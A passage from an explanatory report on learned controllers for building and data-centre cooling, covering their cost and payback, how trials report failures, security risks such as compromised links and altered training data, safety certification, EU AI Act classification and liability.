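At $1,000 a day, those 239 days would cost $239,000. In a building that spends $100,000 a year on energy, a 13 per cent saving would take about 18 years to recover that amount. If only the 60 days of deployment had to be repeated, payback would take less than five years, excluding maintenance costs. Learned control therefore makes most financial sense in a large plant, or where the development work can be spread across many similar units. Amazon's system cost $50,000 a year, about $5 a unit, and its designers estimated savings of more than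 $250,000.

### Counting failures as well as kilowatt-hours

Trials report safety much less carefully than savings. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend that future papers describe the electricity tariff, the building, the level of control and the climate. Their list omits temperature violations and how often the backup took over. The summary of Wang and Dong's comparison attributes most control failures to communication problems but does not give their number or effects.

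Guo and colleagues are more open about the hot day on which their controller kept the chilled water too warm. They call it a failure and report that a hand-written safety program had to override the controller after an hour. But their 16.8 per cent saving excludes the hot days on which the controller struggled. The Zurich team also excluded days with long connection failures from its comparison. Leaving such days out can make sense when measuring how well a policy saves energy, but an owner has to run the system on those days too.

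These trials are too short to establish safety, however well they are reported. If no failure occurs in N independent days, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the daily failure rate is about 3/N. Four weeks may be enough to detect a 10 per cent saving, but four weeks without a serious failure are still consistent with a rate of one every nine days, and a year without one is consistent with a rate of three a year.

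Showing that serious failures happen less than once a decade would take about 30 years of operation without one. Ninety similar plants could together accumulate that in four months, but an owner would learn little about heatwaves or frost if those months were a mild summer. Smaller violations are more common, so a trial can measure them much sooner. For each controller, researchers could report how far and for how long temperatures exceeded their limits, and how often the safety program or a person had to step in.

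## Security, standards and law for learned building controllers

A failure rate measured in a trial describes faults that occur by chance. An intruder can cause several faults at once and choose when they happen, so even years without an incident are weak evidence about the risk of an attack. A building management system can be attacked with or without a learned controller, but connecting the controller adds a link to the outside world, makes the system depend more on sensor readings, and introduces training data that someone could alter.

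### New ways into the plant

An intruder who controlled the link between a plant and cloud software such as Google's could send settings to the plant, and only the on-site checks could stop them. A supplier may run controllers in many buildings, so one stolen account or corrupted update could affect all of them at once. Amazon's operators enter setpoints by hand, partly because of concern about how much access the software would otherwise gain.

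False sensor readings can mislead fixed rules as well as learned controllers, but engineers can work out the effect on a rule more easily. ASHRAE's rules for starting a chiller use both load and water temperature, so one bad instrument is less likely to keep the chiller off. BCOOLER's networks combined up to 50 readings, and engineers have to test how far a change in one reading would shift the commands because they can't tell from the networks' weights. A safety filter that relies on the same false reading gives no protection against the error.

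The hotel project's temperature forecaster recovered from brief false spikes but was more vulnerable to lasting errors. This gives a rough idea of the effect of deliberate interference, although the test did not involve any.

Altered training data can do harm for longer. In the earlier example of a server aisle, each unit of fan slowdown warms the air by 0.2°C and the aisle is half a degree below its limit. Suppose a share p of the training records wrongly shows no warming, and those records otherwise resemble the rest. The safety filter then learns an effect of 0.2·(1 − p) per unit, and the warming it really allows is

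actual warming = 0.5 / (1 − p)

If a tenth of the records are false, the aisle warms by 0.56°C, which a modest safety margin would absorb. If half are false, it warms by 1°C, twice the available headroom. Locking the intruder out does not undo what the controller learned from the false records, so the operator has to remove them and retrain it, as after a sensor fault.

The records are also worth keeping confidential. A data centre's cooling load shows how busy its computers are, and the list of limits that engineers write for a learned controller would show an intruder where the plant is vulnerable.

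### What the security agencies recommend

The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and the agencies' definition explicitly includes building management systems. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for owners of critical infrastructure.

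The agencies recommend first checking whether an established technology would meet the need. For a building with crude control rules, ASHRAE's published sequences may be enough. If the owner still chooses AI, the agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. Their example is a maintenance program that reads data and makes recommendations.

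That arrangement suits a controller in shadow mode, but a controller that runs the plant has to get its commands into the building. One solution is to train the policy elsewhere and run it on a computer in the building. The only inward traffic is then an occasional new policy file, which staff can test before installing it. The agencies also suggest asking vendors whether their products can work on site or without a continuous internet connection. A local policy keeps running when the link fails, but its owner has another computer to maintain and secure.

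CISA and its partners also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This advice is harder to follow, because Google's operators had already found that vetting and carrying out recommendations took too much effort. For systems that update control logic, the agencies offer a more practical version, in which safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes in the plant's state can trigger a human check. They also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to practise running the plant manually.

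The agencies also recommend that operators log the AI system's inputs and outputs, and give it an identity distinct from those of staff and other machines. After an incident, an investigator could then tell whether the policy, an operator or the old rules sent a command. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false information.

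### Why a learned component is hard to certify

Functional safety is the engineering of protective systems, such as a switch that stops a chiller before its water freezes. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems of this kind. Engineers identify a hazard, define a safety function that prevents it, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels according to the risk. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, a level 1 function must fail less than one time in ten when needed, and each higher level divides that limit by ten.

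Testing alone can rarely demonstrate such rates. Under the 3/N limit that also applies to field trials, showing that a function meets level 2 would take about 300 independent tests without a failure, or 300 years at one real emergency a year. Engineers therefore analyse the design as well as testing it. For a thermostat and a relay, they can list the ways each part fails and use known failure rates. They also document how they specified, built and checked the function, since a mistake in the specification would affect every copy.

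A neural network fits this process badly. Engineers cannot list its failures by reading its weights, and its records contain few of the emergencies it would have to handle. Each retraining changes the network, which would then need a new assessment. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants, and that the AI's decisions can be hard to trace in an audit. Small policies are more promising. For example, software can check a thermostat's decision tree leaf by leaf.

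The standards bodies have begun to address the problem. The technical report TR 5469, by ISO/IEC (2024), covers three ways of combining AI with functional safety:

- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

TR 5469 sets no mandatory requirements, as the company Nemko explains, so a vendor's reference to it does not prove that a product is safe. In May 2024 ISO/IEC registered a project for a successor, TS 22440, whose first part is to contain requirements. A second part gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. TS 22440 covers the same three arrangements.

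### Keeping the protection separate

Cooling plants usually use the second arrangement. The learned controller chooses setpoints to save energy, while a conventional device with its own sensor stops the chiller or starts backup cooling. The two are separate only if the controller cannot change the device's settings or switch it off, and the device's commands override the controller's. Engineers can then certify the device without proving anything about the neural network's weights.

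The network still affects the risk, because it influences how often the plant needs protection:

accidents per year = emergencies per year × probability that the protection fails

Suppose a protective device fails on average once in every 100 emergencies. If the old control rules cause an emergency every five years, an accident happens on average once in 500 years. If a learned controller saves energy by running closer to the limit and causes an emergency every year, an accident happens on average once in 100 years. The device's certificate would be the same in both cases, so an owner should record how often the device acts, even if it has never failed.

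A device that protects the equipment may leave people or servers without cooling. For example, a freeze switch protects the chiller from freezing by stopping it. A data-centre owner therefore needs another function that keeps the servers cool or shuts them down, and this function should not depend on the same chiller, sensor or network.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk, including quality criteria for training data, technical documentation, cybersecurity and a quality management system. A cooling controller could be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs assessment by an outside body, or a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure here covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

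*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers their health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation do not qualify, but a further paragraph overrides this exception for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". A vendor therefore cannot exclude its product from the definition just by calling it an energy optimiser.

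The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, before the amendment, take a narrower view of critical infrastructure. The system has to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes software that only improves efficiency or cost. Assessors should consider whether an independent backup could prevent the damage. The operator must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that an EU country has identified as essential under a separate directive on resilience.

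The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help predict how authorities will apply the Act, but they acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The amendment's override for dangerous failures may also cover systems that the draft excludes as optimisers.

The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator who retrains a controller every night would need to know when an update counts as a significant change.

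Technical standards for meeting these duties are late. A supplier that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. Only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

### An office and a data centre

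The table applies the critical-infrastructure test to two controllers. Both write setpoints, and both leave conventional protection in place.

| Question | Office chiller optimiser | Data-centre cooling controller |
|---|---|---|
| Does it serve a listed kind of infrastructure? | No | Yes, if the site provides data-centre or cloud services |
| Is the operator a designated critical entity? | Irrelevant here | Depends on the country's decision |
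| Is its purpose protective? | No | No |
| Could its failure endanger people or property? | Unlikely with working protection | Depends on how independent the protection is |
| Likely result | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk, but less certain |

The office controller does not meet the first condition of the test. That could change if the same plant supplied a district-cooling network, because the European Commission counts district cooling as part of the supply of heating. The product route would matter if a manufacturer built a learned component into a chiller and relied on it to prevent dangerous pressure. For AI safety components in machinery, Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 leave the detailed requirements to further rules under the EU's machinery law.

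The data-centre controller resembles one of the Commission's examples, a program that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid. The draft treats that program as not high-risk because other systems handle the core safety functions, but it classifies an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. The cooling controller would be much closer to the fire alarm system if it alone decided when to start emergency cooling or shut down overheating servers.

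The hardest case is a controller meant to save energy whose failure could destroy servers before the backup responds. The new definition covers dangers to property, but the override for optimisers mentions only "health and safety", so lawyers could disagree about whether damaged hardware is enough to trigger the override. An owner can reduce the doubt by installing fast, independent protection, which also makes the plant safer.

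The categories do not always match the severity of the harm. The listed kinds of infrastructure do not include a hospital's own cooling plant, although its failure can disrupt treatment. A controller at a designated data centre could face stricter duties even if an outage mainly interrupted online services.

### Who answers for a failure

Suppose a technician recalibrates a sensor, the learned policy then sets the water temperature too high, and the backup fails to take over. The operator maintained the sensor, the vendor trained the policy, and a contractor may have connected the backup. CISA and its partners say humans remain responsible for functional safety. They recommend agreeing in advance what the operator, the AI supplier, the equipment supplier and any contractor must each do.

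They also list terms that an owner can negotiate with vendors:

- details of the AI features and the software components behind them
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can act improperly
- rules on where the plant's data go and whether the vendor may train on them
- the operator's right to switch AI features off.

A contract for a learned controller also needs to name who maintains the list of limits, who approves a new policy, and who tells the vendor about changes to the plant. In the example, the vendor could have retrained the policy or lowered the setpoint if someone had reported the recalibration.

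For high-risk systems, the amended Act makes part of this compulsory. The provider, usually the vendor, must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, access and help it needs to comply. An operator who turns an ordinary optimiser into a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's duties. The original vendor must then cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out that change to its product. An operator who uses an energy optimiser as the plant's emergency protection could therefore take on both the risk and the legal duties.

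A vendor may not know that its customer is a critical entity, because the European Commission does not require operators to disclose this. The customer can instead demand a compliant product in its procurement documents, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

Who pays for ruined servers or lost business depends on the contracts, the insurance and the applicable liability law, not on the AI Act's fines. Before the controller goes live, an owner should ask the insurer whether the policy covers damage from an automated command, a cyberattack or a failed software update. After an accident, the insurer will need to know which of these happened, and the plant's logs may be the only evidence.
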